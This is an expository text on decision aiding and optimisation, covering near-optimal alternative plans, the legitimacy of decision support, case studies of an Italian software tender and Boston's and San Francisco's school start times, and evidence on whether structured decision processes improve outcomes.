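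Suppose the lakeside town can now afford to serve everyone, and building in districts 1 to 6 costs €1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 million. Three pairs of opposite districts tied when the analyst counted only clinics, but they differ in cost. The council accepts a margin of 15%.

| Step | What the program minimises | Plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Cost | Districts 1 and 4 | €2.0 million |
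| **2** | *x*₁ + *x*₄, spending at most €2.3 million | Districts 2 and 5 | €2.1 million |
| **3** | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₄ + *x*₅, spending at most €2.3 million | Districts 3 and 6 | €2.3 million |

In step 2, choosing districts 3 and 6 would also have avoided the first two sites, so the analyst has to set the program to choose the cheaper of two equally different plans. The search ends after step 3 because every plan within the margin repeats an earlier one.

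The council can compare these plans on matters the model left out. The cheapest plan puts a clinic in the home district of 40,000 residents, and the most expensive does so for 50,000. Some councillors may think the additional 10,000 residents are worth €300,000. A margin of 10% would have excluded the third plan, so the client should know what a margin excludes before choosing it.

Energy planners use the method widely. According to *G-ORACLE* (2026), Neumann and Brown found that near-optimal designs for a renewable power system differ enough to leave policymakers considerable freedom. If every quantity can vary continuously and every relationship is linear, any mixture of two near-optimal plans is also near-optimal. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) relies on a property of this kind to map all the designs within 10% of the lowest cost, rather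 than just a few examples. The town cannot mix plans in this way, because it cannot build part of a clinic.

### A campus with 691 plans

Bergup and colleagues applied the method to Ruhr University Bochum, which needs a carbon-free energy supply by 2045. They interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff and a climate campaigner, and turned the interviewees' objectives into 11 measures, such as investment cost and the number of lorries crossing the campus. For most measures, the program searched for plans that used as much or as little as possible of the technologies that most influenced that measure.

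The search used margins of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and produced 691 plans, counting the cheapest one and some duplicates. These plans give the university hardly any guidance, because almost every technology ranged from the least to the most that the model allowed, and only buying electricity from the grid was indispensable.

The researchers therefore went back to the stakeholders, obtained 11 sets of preferences and ranked all the plans by each set. The cheapest plan ranked between 50th and 200th, and was in the top tenth for only three of the 11 sets. No plan was in the top tenth for every set, but all the plans that reached a top tenth used the deep geothermal plant and the data centre's waste heat at full capacity. The university could therefore find agreement on those two parts even though people still disagreed about the system as a whole.

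The ranks deserve some caution because they depend on which plans the search happened to produce, and many plans had nearly equal scores. The ranks came from a model of each stakeholder's preferences, and the stakeholders did not judge the 691 plans themselves. Several stakeholders considered technical reliability important, but the energy model did not cover it. Bergup and colleagues justify the 30% margin by citing earlier research on what is generally acceptable, which may not persuade the people who would have to pay.

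Some plans also contained equipment that would never run. When set to maximise certain technologies with margins above 5%, the program spent the spare money on unused capacity. The same thing would happen in the lakeside town if the analyst asked for as many clinics as €3.0 million could buy. The program would add a clinic in district 5 to those in districts 1 and 4, although everyone already had service.

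### Near-optimal in every future

A plan within 10% of the best at today's prices may be far from the best at tomorrow's. Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, deal with this by applying the margin to every scenario at once. For each plan *x* and scenario *s*, they calculate the regret

(cost of *x* in *s* − lowest possible cost in *s*) / lowest possible cost in *s*,

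and keep only the plans whose regret stays below a chosen limit in all scenarios.

They tested this on an industrial energy system in Germany with uncertain prices for energy and carbon certificates. The most cautious plan cost at most 2.2% more than the best plan for the scenario that occurred. Plans designed as if one scenario were certain cost up to 30.9% more.

Raising the limit a little gave the planners much more choice. At a limit of 3.5%, the range of possible capacities was on average about 60% as wide as at 10%. But much of that range was surplus capacity that would hardly operate, so the planners gained fewer useful options than the percentages suggest.

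### Why the client's approval is not enough

Suppose the model passes every check and the council is happy with districts 3 and 6. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2022), in *What is legitimate decision support?*, call such advice valid, meaning that it makes technical sense to the analyst and that the client can understand and use it. They argue that validity is not enough when the decision affects other people, who can resist it or change their behaviour.

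In the late 1960s, New York's fire department asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, where to put its fire stations. The project succeeded technically, but political controversy and disputes with the trade unions greatly weakened the effect of its proposals. Boston's school authorities later withdrew a computed schedule of start times after a public outcry.

An earlier paper, *Model legitimisation in operational research* (Landry, Banville and Oral, 1996), describes legitimation as comparing an action with a "code" of values and norms. Meinard and Tsoukiàs object that the paper never makes clear what this code is. Political philosophers do not agree on a code either. Some judge a decision by the procedure used to reach it, and others by its results. A majority vote to deny a minority access to education may satisfy the first group but not the second.

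Meinard and Tsoukiàs do not choose between these theories. They treat each as a supply of arguments, and call decision support legitimate if somebody produces a justification for it that meets two conditions:

- *Effectiveness*: the justification actually convinces the people to whom the analyst addresses it.
- *Truthfulness*: the analyst has built it by actively seeking as many and as varied counterarguments as possible, including from outsiders and people on the margins of the process.

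Judging by effectiveness alone would reward a skilful manipulator. Misleading arguments usually work by hiding inconvenient facts, so an analyst who looks for them makes deception harder. In the lakeside town, a resident of district 2 might say that the road to district 3 has no pavement, so she cannot walk there with a pram. Her objection challenges the assumption that a clinic serves both neighbouring districts. The analyst must either answer it or change the constraint.

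The theory also gives a different view of COMPAS, software that produces risk scores for American judges and that critics accuse of racial discrimination. Fairness has several formal definitions, many of them incompatible, so both critics and defenders of the software can appeal to it. Meinard and Tsoukiàs think the problem is that the software imposes one idea of fairness without explanation or discussion. That is a serious charge, but even a fully documented score could treat people unjustly, and the critics' arguments about its results would still need an answer.

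Meinard and Tsoukiàs claim that if the search for counterarguments is thorough and the defence against them effective, the justification will convince everyone "by definition". This is true only because "effective" already includes convincing people. The owner of the plot in district 1 may follow every step of the justification and still be angry about losing the sale. If one such person could make the advice illegitimate, no plan with losers would pass. Requiring an answer that others can examine seems more workable, and it fits the paper's view that every justification is provisional.

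The paper leaves other difficulties unresolved. Convincing a trade union's representative is different from convincing its members, and a justification that deals with every objection may be too long to read.

### Is legitimacy the analyst's business?

Meinard and Tsoukiàs argue that nobody can separate the study of what people consider legitimate from the question of what is legitimate. A researcher who words a survey about legitimacy has already taken a position on what matters, they say, and many respondents have no opinion until the survey makes them form one. They are responding to the view that scientists may study opinions about legitimacy but should leave the question of what is legitimate to moralists. An analyst could hold a similar view, that legitimacy is a matter for politics because councillors answer to the voters and analysts answer to the council. Meinard and Tsoukiàs add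 that the problem of legitimacy also arises in private firms, where a reorganisation gives some people more responsibility at the expense of others.

These replies show that an analyst's work is never neutral, but they do not give the analyst the authority to overrule the council on behalf of the residents, who could not vote the analyst out. A sensible division of responsibility is for the council to decide whose interests come first, and for the analyst to answer for choices that nobody else is likely to notice, such as treating a neighbouring district as served.

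*Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* proposes testing each of those choices by whether the analyst could explain it, justify it before a court of appeal and defend it against a hostile analyst. It also calls on analysts to form their own view of the client's problem and to know the exceptional circumstances in which their advice would no longer hold.

Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs regard some other questions as personal. They write that each analyst must decide whether to build models for military operations, and that the profession cannot set a guideline. Other professions do set such limits. Medical associations, for instance, forbid doctors to take part in torture.

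The paper also recommends that analysts consider distant consequences. When American Airlines began using mathematical methods to adjust ticket prices, nobody foresaw that train and bus companies would do the same and that travellers would change their habits. The airline's analysts were hardly at fault for missing this, but they could have asked what would happen if every competitor adopted the same method.

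### When something changes afterwards

A recommendation is easier to revise if it includes the conditions it depends on. For the lakeside town it might read: "Build in districts 1 and 4 for about €2.0 million. If either plot becomes unavailable, or the cost rises by more than €100,000, build in districts 2 and 5." Dent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *The use of multiple models within an organisation*, want every model result given to a decision maker to include its uncertainty. They also point out that an organisation that reviews new information and does nothing has decided to keep its present course.

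Tsoukiàs illustrates revision with a person planning an evening, who prefers seeing a friend to going out alone, and going out alone to staying at home. Helen is busy, Mary dislikes both the cinema and discos, and the options with Bob do not appeal. The person decides to go out alone, but by then it is too late to find a restaurant or a concert, so the evening ends in the bar across the street. The order of preference never changed, but news about the friends removed the best option, and time, which had not mattered at first, then limited where the person could go alone.

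The client and analyst can therefore keep most of their work and revisit only the part that the change affects. Tsoukiàs suggests agreeing in advance on a normal formulation and on the exceptions that would replace it, though he leaves the formal details to other work.

| What changes | What to reopen | In the lakeside town |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | The data in the evaluation model | Land in district 4 costs €200,000 more, so districts 2 and 5 become the cheapest plan |
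| **Values** | The criteria, and perhaps the problem formulation | The council wants as many people as possible to have a clinic in their own district, so it prefers districts 3 and 6 |
| **Alternatives** | The problem formulation | A company offers a mobile clinic, for which the model has no variable |
| **Participants** | The description of the problem situation | A neighbouring town offers to share the cost if its residents can use the clinics |

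Opponents of a plan can exploit revision by demanding a new study whenever a figure changes. If the sensitivity analysis shows that the new figure would not change the advice, the council has a reason to refuse a new study.

The cost of revising also depends on what the council has already built. If the plot in district 4 becomes unavailable before work starts, the town can switch to districts 2 and 5 for an extra €100,000. If it becomes unavailable after the clinic in district 1 has opened, no single remaining site can serve districts 3, 4 and 5. The cheapest remedy is then to build in both 2 and 5 for another €2.1 million, although those two clinics could serve the whole town without the one in district 1. The analyst should advise the council to secure both plots before it builds on either.

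## Two real cases: a software tender and Boston's school day

The clients in the clinic examples are invented, and they are more cooperative than most real ones. Two real projects are documented well enough to follow from the first request to the outcome. In the 1990s an Italian company chose mapping software with the help of analysts who did very little computing. In 2017 Boston's school district used an advanced algorithm on two problems, then adopted one solution and abandoned the other.

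### A request that nobody could answer yet

In early 1996 a large Italian company that ran a network service wanted a geographical information system, software that would hold maps of its network and services across the country. Its information systems department asked a team in an affiliated research agency to study the market. Paschetta and Tsoukiàs, in *A real world MCDA application*, describe what followed from the inside, since both of them advised the team. (MCDA is multi-criteria decision aid.)

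No product on the market did what the company needed, so a supplier would have to combine existing modules and write the rest. The request sounded like a survey but implied advice on a purchase worth several million euros. The team could describe the products on hundreds of attributes, but it did not know how to reach an overall judgement or what the judgement was for. It rejected a weighted sum as meaningless because most of its information was grades and descriptions.

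The team went to the agency's software evaluation unit, where Paschetta worked, and the unit brought in Tsoukiàs. Tsoukiàs points out in *A real Decision Aiding Process* that this produced three clients. The advisers helped the team, the team helped the information systems manager, and the manager advised the company. The manager would have to take the result to a committee that included the acquisitions manager, a lawyer and a delegate of the chief executive. Besides the software, the people involved worried about time, money, European regulations and who held power within the company and the research agency.

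The advisers first told the team to go back and negotiate a clearer task. The market study became a technical evaluation of the offers suppliers would make in a call for tenders. The team also considered evaluating the suppliers, but dropped the idea because the technology was too new to have established producers. It left out cost because the manager had not asked for it. The team discussed only one part of the formulation at length, which was whether to rank the offers or rate them. It chose to rate them against fixed standards, since the best of six offers could still be a bad one.

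### Months of definitions, minutes of arithmetic

For legal reasons, the call for tenders had to outline the evaluation, so the team designed much of the model before it had seen an offer. The first list of attributes was far too long, so the advisers asked of each one whether a difference on that attribute alone could separate two offers. This helped to remove more than 30% of them. The final model had seven main criteria, six for quality and one for the speed of a prototype. Below them were 134 basic attributes and 49 points in the hierarchy where the team combined several grades into one.

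Each of those points needed its own rule. One criterion, for example, had eight parts with a total weight of 36. Functionality and integration with the data manager had 8 each, the development environment had 5, and the other five parts shared the remaining 15. An offer earned a grade if parts with a combined weight of at least 29 supported that grade. An offer with poor functionality could reach at most 28, so it failed however good its other parts were. The team had first decided which combinations of strengths should be enough, then chosen weights that gave that result.

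Defining all this took four to five months. The team then ran the model on a spreadsheet and graded six offers by applying simple rules about 300 times, without using an optimisation procedure.

The real offers still exposed a fault in the rules. The team had decided that one "unacceptable" part would make the whole unacceptable, but after seeing the offers it also wanted a milder rule, under which a low grade on one part would only limit the grade of the whole. Changing a rule that late in a tender is risky because it can favour a particular bidder. The team was stricter about changing its grades. By the end some members had learned enough to want to revise them, but the team left them unchanged in the final report because late changes could have been unfair to the suppliers.

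### Three rankings and a tie

Two of the six offers were unacceptable on one of the quality criteria. Offer 2 was at least good on all six criteria. Offer 5 was no better than acceptable on some of them, but its prototype was excellent, while offer 2's was good. The manager could not choose an offer from the ratings alone, so the team added a ranking and tried three ways of using the prototype tests.

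| Role of the prototype tests | Ranking of the offers |
|---|---|
| **As important as the six quality criteria together** | 2 and 5 incomparable, then 3, 4, 6, 1 |
| **Used only to separate ties on quality** | 2, 5, 3, 4, 6, 1 |
| **A seventh criterion, with 4 of 19 points** | 2, 5, then 3 and 4 tied, 6, 1 |

The team adopted the third version after discussing it with the client. It was a compromise between members who trusted only the tests and members who gave them little weight. One offer outranked another if at least 16 of the 19 points supported it. An offer with a worse prototype could get at most 15, so offer 2 could not outrank offer 5. Offer 5 did not outrank offer 2 either.

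The team then ranked the offers by the number of offers each one outranked minus the number that outranked it. Offer 2 scored 4 and offer 5 scored 2. A second standard procedure tied the two for first, and the team preferred the first procedure because it gave a single winner. That is a weak reason for choosing offer 2. A better one is that offer 2 outranked offer 5 on the quality criteria, with 13 of their 15 points.

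The manager then asked whether the results could be expressed as numbers, to weigh against the price when negotiating with the acquisitions manager. The team replied in an appendix that numbers assigned to these grades could not show how much money a better grade was worth, but offered to work out those trade-offs properly. The manager understood the answer, was very satisfied with the report and chose to negotiate alone.

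Some months later the advisers asked the team what it thought of the work. The team valued being able to justify every step to its superiors, and felt that the model belonged to it. But it found the evaluation too detailed and too slow, because the company needed the software by a certain date and the technology could change completely in six months. The team also thought that any method that organised the whole process would have helped, which supports using a structured process more than it supports outranking methods in particular. The evidence is limited, because the advisers are reporting on their own project and their account ends when the team delivers its recommendation. The team's approval doesn't show that the company bought the right software.

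### Boston's buses

Boston's problem required a lot of computation. Staff had planned bus routes by hand for 125 public schools and more than 80 private and charter schools. The district held a competition for a better method, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won it.

The best routes for one school can be bad for the city. Suppose school A needs four buses for a 7:30 start. School B starts at 8:30 and can use either three buses on long routes or four on short ones. Three is better for B alone, but the long routes have to begin before the buses have finished at A, so the city needs seven buses. With short routes, the four buses from A can go on to B, and the city needs only four.

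Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) explain how their algorithm handles this in *From School Buses to Start Times*. It assigns pupils to stops and generates several sets of routes for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It then picks one set per school to minimise the number of buses the whole district needs, and links the trips into a daily schedule for each bus. In their tests, choosing between two sets of routes per school improved performance by 20% compared with using the set that was best for each school on its own.

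The algorithm covered Boston with 530 buses instead of 650. The district cautiously removed only 50 in autumn 2017, which saved almost $5 million a year. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

Route Fifty (2019) reported that, after the change, the district ran the algorithm each summer to produce a master schedule and then adjusted it by hand during the year. About ten transport officers dealt with unforeseen problems, according to The 74. The district could also check the main result by counting buses and timing rides. Few families had a reason to object to a route that took no longer than before.

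### A model for start times

One bus can serve several schools only if they start at different times. Since 1990 Boston had divided its schools into three groups, starting at about 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30. The groups were supposed to swap times every five years, but the district never enforced this. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, which doctors consider too early for teenagers, and 33% of elementary students finished after 4:00, when it can already be dark in winter.

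The district wanted more high school students to start after 8:00 and fewer young children to finish after 4:00. It also wanted to give priority to schools with many pupils with special needs, move money from buses to classrooms, and do all this fairly. The MIT team expressed these aims as a cost for each school's start time, *tᵢ*, plus a cost for each pair of start times, and looked for the schedule that minimised

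Σ *aᵢ*(*tᵢ*) + Σ *bᵢⱼ*(*tᵢ*, *tⱼ*).

The first sum runs over the schools. For a high school, *aᵢ* might be large at 7:30 and small at 8:30. The second sum runs over pairs of schools, and *bᵢⱼ* is small when the same buses can easily serve both. The district set weights that determined how much each aim counted.

There were far too many possible schedules to check them all, so the program started from one and improved it. It repeatedly picked a few schools at random and found the best times for them while keeping the rest fixed, until it found no further improvement. The resulting schedule is very good by the model's standard, but the method does not guarantee that it is the best.

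The team explored tens of thousands of trade-offs. A schedule designed around transport would have needed only 450 buses, but the district did not choose it. Raising parents' satisfaction by one point on the team's measure could require dozens more buses. Under the schedule the district chose, 6% of high school students would start before 8:00 and 15% of elementary pupils would finish after 4:00. Estimates of the yearly saving ranged from $12 million to $18 million.

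### Two weeks in December

On 6 December 2017 the School Committee unanimously approved the policy behind the schedule, and families saw the new times the next day. Chakrabarti and Bruzek (2017) reported that 105 of the 125 schools would change. The median change was one hour, but WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that 17 schools would open at least two hours earlier. At one elementary school, the day would end at 1:55 instead of 4:10.

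Some changes seemed to contradict the plan's aims. The Henderson School, which teaches children with and without special needs together from kindergarten to the end of high school, would have started at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One of its pupils was a three-year-old with a feeding tube whose family already needed almost two hours to leave the house. Parents could not ask for a new calculation for a single school.

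A petition against the plan gathered nearly 9,000 signatures, and five city councillors asked the district to reconsider, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). The superintendent, Tommy Chang, paused the plan and arranged ten public meetings. The district dropped the plan on 22 December.

### Did the consultation fail?

In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, published in The Regulatory Review, Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman blames much of the failure on the process. The district had held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people. But Goodman argues that the district had neither made clear how the new times would alter children's days nor let families try the model.

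The district's own figures support this criticism. Boston Public Schools' *Adjusting School Start Times* (2017), presented to the School Committee three weeks before the vote, lists 8,467 survey replies from parents and staff and 1,660 feedback forms. The district had met just over 300 community members at 17 events, or about 18 per event. The Dorchester Reporter's *At BPS bell time meetings, pleas for compassion and incorporating feedback* reported that around 100 people came to each meeting once families knew their new times.

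People who answered the survey rated possible start times for their own child or school, but they could not judge the schedule because they had not seen one. A group of parents and students complained in the Bay State Banner's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents, students* that nobody at the meetings had known that more schools would start at 7:30 or earlier. The survey did include such early times, and most people preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30. But the district never asked how much disruption people would accept in return for later high school starts.

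Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, thinks a better explanation could have saved the plan. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, Ito (2018) writes that people would have agreed the new schedule was better on the whole if they had understood what the algorithm was for. Nobody tested this, and there is reason to doubt it. A parent who works until five would still need childcare from 1:55, even if she understood the algorithm's purpose. After-school care for two children at one centre already cost more than $700 a month. Goodman accepts that the changes may have been unacceptable to too many families however the district explained them.

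### Did the model leave out the cost of change?

The district's stated aims did not include keeping a school's present hours. The model therefore applied no penalty for moving a school by two hours, as long as the schedule served the other aims. The aims also favoured early finishes for young children but included nothing about any harm from starting at 7:15.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from people who worked on the plan. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, which district officials helped to write, attributes the opposition that stopped the plan to the size of the changes. Many of the protesting parents told WBUR that they supported later high school starts but could not see why their own schools' start times had to change so much. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, wanted no school's start time to change by more than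 an hour from one year to the next.

The model could have handled this. Wu's limit is a simple constraint on *tᵢ*. The team could also have added a penalty for change to *aᵢ*, though the form of the penalty matters. A penalty per minute is the same for eight schools that move by 15 minutes as for one school that moves by two hours, because both total 120 minutes. If the penalty is the square of the change in hours, the eight small moves add 8 × 0.25² = 0.5 and the large one adds 2² = 4, so the program will avoid large moves where possible. Bertsimas and colleagues agree that families' concerns could become objectives in the model.

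The district maintained that most schools had to change their start times to achieve its aims, some by two hours or more. Limiting changes to one hour would have brought more stability, but it might have cost several million dollars a year or left more teenagers with early starts. The council and the families needed to see that comparison before the vote.

### Did organised parents block a fairer plan?

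The old start times favoured better-off families. Bertsimas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between a neighbourhood's household income and how late its elementary schools started. According to WGBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes for Elementary Students* (2017), 10% of white pupils started before 8:00, compared with 31% of black and 27% of Latino pupils. The plan would have made these shares almost equal.

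Ito had co-signed a newspaper article that criticised how the city had set the algorithm's priorities. He changed his mind when the MIT team showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, in a district where about 15% of families are white. He concluded that many of the changes had disadvantaged privileged families, who then organised to stop them.

But the people photographed at a meeting are a poor guide to who opposed the plan. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed it together with two other groups. Their statement, Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, argues that parents of colour more often have low-paid jobs with fixed hours, so the same change would hurt them more. The groups calculated that more than two-thirds of black and Latino elementary pupils would start before 8:00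 or after 9:00, the times families liked least.

The district, by contrast, reported that about 54% of the students in each major racial group would start between 8:00 and 9:00. Both figures can be right, because the district counted all students and the civil rights groups counted only the younger ones, whose schools had to give up later start times to the high schools. The plan achieved equality among young children partly by giving more of them early starts. Just under half of the elementary pupils in every group would have started before 8:00, which was worse than before for black, Latino and white pupils.

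Privileged parents probably had more influence than others, and families who liked their new times had less reason to turn up. But that does not explain why groups speaking for poorer families also wanted the plan stopped. Both opposed it because the model left out the disruption of changing school times. The district discovered this omission only after the vote, partly because it had consulted families poorly. If it had shown them a draft schedule in October, the MIT team could have learned from a few evenings of complaints which objective was missing, while there was still time to run the program again.

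### San Francisco tries a different way

Two members of the MIT team, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later returned to the problem of school start times, working with Zhen Lian, now at Yale. In December 2020 San Francisco's school district asked Delarue for help. A new state law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00 by the autumn of 2022. The city's schools used as many as 18 different start times.

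According to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the obstacle is that officials and researchers keep waiting for each other. Officials know what a schedule has to achieve but need researchers to compute it, and the researchers do not know all the aims. In the paper's mathematical model of this exchange, making the two sides less dependent on each other helps more than making either side faster.

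They therefore gave the officials a tool to use on their own. UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, describes it as a Google spreadsheet in which officials ticked the constraints they wanted and got back the best schedules that met them. The researchers used a rougher estimate of bus costs so that the program could produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. Delarue said they were looking for schedules that were "good enough" and would not ruin the bus budget.

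The tool let officials explore thousands of near-optimal schedules and, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), see how much each one would disrupt existing routines. Boston's stated aims had left out this disruption. By April 2021 the district had chosen a schedule with start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. It changed the times of all 133 schools that year and saved more than $5 million a year on transport.

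In a survey the following year, a majority of elementary school families and staff approved of the changes. In *Surprise?*, a student project on the survey, Patel (2023) analysed 6,304 responses, mostly from parents, and found an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. Parents whose school got their first choice of time averaged 4.09, but those with their second choice averaged 2.73 and those with their third choice 1.84. Response rates ranged from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others.

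San Francisco changed start times at a larger share of its schools than Boston had planned to, so a plan with many changes does not have to fail. But San Francisco had advantages that Boston lacked. The law required it to act. Its earliest start was 7:50, so no young child had to be at school by 7:15. Above all, its schools were teaching online when officials chose the new times, and many families would have had to change their morning routines that autumn anyway. The interactive tool may well have helped, but its effect cannot be separated from the effects of the law and the pandemic.

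## Does the longer process lead to better decisions?

Almost every claim that a longer decision aiding process is worthwhile is open to the same doubt as the claim for San Francisco's interactive tool, because something else may explain the success.

### Why it is hard to test

The longer process is hard to compare with a shorter one. A city chooses its clinic sites perhaps once in twenty years. Nobody can repeat the choice with an analyst who skips the interviews, and no other city is similar enough to serve as a control. Clients also decide whether to seek help. Those who pay for months of workshops may have harder problems than other organisations, which would make the process look worse than it is, or they may be more willing to change, which would make it look better.

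Chance adds to the problem, because a good decision can turn out badly. Suppose a careful process raises the chance that a plan succeeds from 50% to 70%. If one city uses the process and another does not, there is still a 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% chance that only the second city succeeds. To detect an improvement of this size by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 90 decisions made with the process and about 90 comparable ones made without it. *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems* acknowledges that events outside the model can also hide the model's effects.

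Researchers often measure the process by checking whether people understand the problem better, agree with one another and use the recommendation. Outcome measures cover what happens afterwards, such as a company's profit or how soon residents can see a doctor. Success on one does not guarantee success on the other, since people can understand each other perfectly and still agree on a bad plan.

In their *Introduction* to a handbook of fifteen decision aiding projects, Bisdorff, Dias and colleagues distinguish tangible results, such as software, from intangible ones, such as knowledge and better relationships. They judge that in many of the projects most of the value came from structuring the problem, after which the remaining steps could be relatively easy. This is the opinion of specialists about work that other specialists chose to report. Six of the fifteen projects were proofs of concept,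 including a retrospective study of a Belgian power plant's choice of cooling system.

### Trials with patients

Researchers can run randomised trials of decision support in medicine, but not for a city's decisions, because thousands of patients face the same decision and can be randomly assigned to receive help or not. A patient decision aid explains the decision, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, combines 209 randomised trials covering 71 different decisions and 107,698 participants.

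| Measure | Result compared with usual care | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | 11.9 points higher on a scale of 100 | 107 |
| **Accurate idea of the risks** | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| **Informed choice that fits the patient's values** | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| **Leaving the decision to the clinician** | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |
| **Regret about the decision** | No difference | 22 |

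The third measure comes closest to measuring whether decisions are better, because it compares the choice with the patient's values. If 40 patients in 100 would normally make a choice that matches their values, an increase of this size would raise that to 70. The reviewers have only moderate confidence in this result, but high confidence in the others.

Surprisingly, patients who chose more in line with their values did not regret their decisions less. This may be because regret depends largely on how the treatment turns out, which the aid cannot control, or because the better match made less difference to patients' lives than the designers hoped. The reviewers call for more research on whether patients keep to the option they chose and on how the aids affect costs. Using the aids with the clinician lengthened consultations by only 1.5 minutes, and using them beforehand did not lengthen them.

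These trials are the best evidence that structured help improves decisions, but they test only part of the process. The designers of an aid for prostate cancer already know who will decide and what the main options are, so the patient starts with a problem that has already been formulated. The trials also compared the aids with usual care, such as general information, rather than with a computed best treatment. They support explaining the options and asking people what they value, but provide no evidence on whether a health office should spend weeks finding out what its problem is.

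### Groups that build a model together

Research on group model building comes closer to answering that question. In group model building, a facilitator helps managers or stakeholders build a model of their situation, usually a system dynamics model, which represents how quantities such as waiting lists grow, shrink and affect one another. *Group model building effectiveness* (Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, 2002) reviewed 107 cases. Most of the reported effects were positive, especially on what participants learned, but few projects had a control group and the researchers measured success in different ways.

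Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, counted at least 45 quantitative studies since 1987, some of them controlled experiments. They found some evidence that building a model improves communication and consensus more than ordinary facilitation does. Nobody had compared group model building with other problem structuring methods, so it is hard to tell whether the system dynamics model matters or whether any shared diagram would work as well. Scott et al. also asked for more objective measures, because much of the evidence came from asking participants.

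Decision conferences are intensive workshops, typically lasting two or three days, in which a facilitator and an analyst build a decision model with the people responsible and show its results on a screen as the group talks. The evidence on them has the same weakness. McCartt and Rohrbaugh (1995), in *Managerial Openness to Change and the Introduction of GDSS*, linked the early success or failure of such conferences to how open the managers were to change. This finding is a practical warning for facilitators, but it also makes comparisons between organisations that hold conferences and those that don't hard to interpret, because openness to change may help a plan succeed even without a conference.

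### How organisational decisions fail

The management researcher Paul Nutt studied how organisations make decisions on their own, rather than evaluating one method. For *Surprising but True: Half the Decisions in Organizations Fail* (1999), he examined 356 decisions in medium-sized and large organisations in the United States and Canada. He judged success mainly by whether the organisation put the decision into use and was still using it two years later. By this standard, about half failed.

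Nutt traced the failures to managers who imposed a solution, limited the search for alternatives and used their power to push the plan through. Managers did better when they explained why action was necessary, set objectives, searched widely and involved the people who mattered. Yet managers used failure-prone tactics in two out of three decisions.

The successful tactics closely resemble the early steps of decision aiding, so defenders of the longer process can cite Nutt's results. But Nutt did not assign the tactics at random. A manager may impose a plan because colleagues already oppose it, in which case the opposition could explain both the tactic and the failure. Lasting use is also an imperfect sign of quality. An organisation can keep a bad computer system for ten years because replacing it would cost too much. The results make it plausible that involving people early helps a decision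 survive, but do not show by how much.

### When staff overrule the computer

Retailers make enough decisions to run experiments that measure the effect on profit. Their computers propose prices or orders, and employees can override these proposals. The experiments test whether a person who sees the computed answer can improve it, which is a narrower question than whether a full decision aiding process leads to better decisions.

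*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer that employs three of the researchers. An algorithm sets the discounts there, and category managers can lower a price further. The first experiment covered about 32,900 products in 12 countries and tested only the half of the managers' changes that a forecast rated worst for profit margins. Blocking these changes for 15 days raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because one group of these products was losing money to begin with.

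The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every change for 13 days. Among products whose prices managers had wanted to change, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly on average, but blocking the changes with the better forecasts reduced profit. Managers knew about fashion trends that the algorithm could not detect, but they also set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm could adjust discounts to local demand. The experiment was too short to show what the company eventually earned on the unsold clothes.

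Results were also mixed at a chain that sells car parts. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The overrides helped for products whose sales were still growing and hurt for mature and declining ones. The reason may be that a new product has too short a sales record for the computer to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need the part.

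Where people intervene may also matter. In a later experiment at a spare parts chain, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants use what they knew about demand to change the forecast that went into the inventory algorithm, which still worked out how much to stock. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone. The two experiments differed in other ways, so they do not prove that changing an input is always better than changing the answer. Kesavan and colleagues also confirmed that a more accurate forecast need not mean more profit, which is a reason to be careful with any measure other than the final outcome.

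Some overrides reveal a factor that the model left out. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues studied 19,417 product-store combinations at a supermarket chain. Store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The ordering system minimised inventory costs but ignored the work of unpacking and shelving, which the managers had to organise. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than they had, with similar stock levels.

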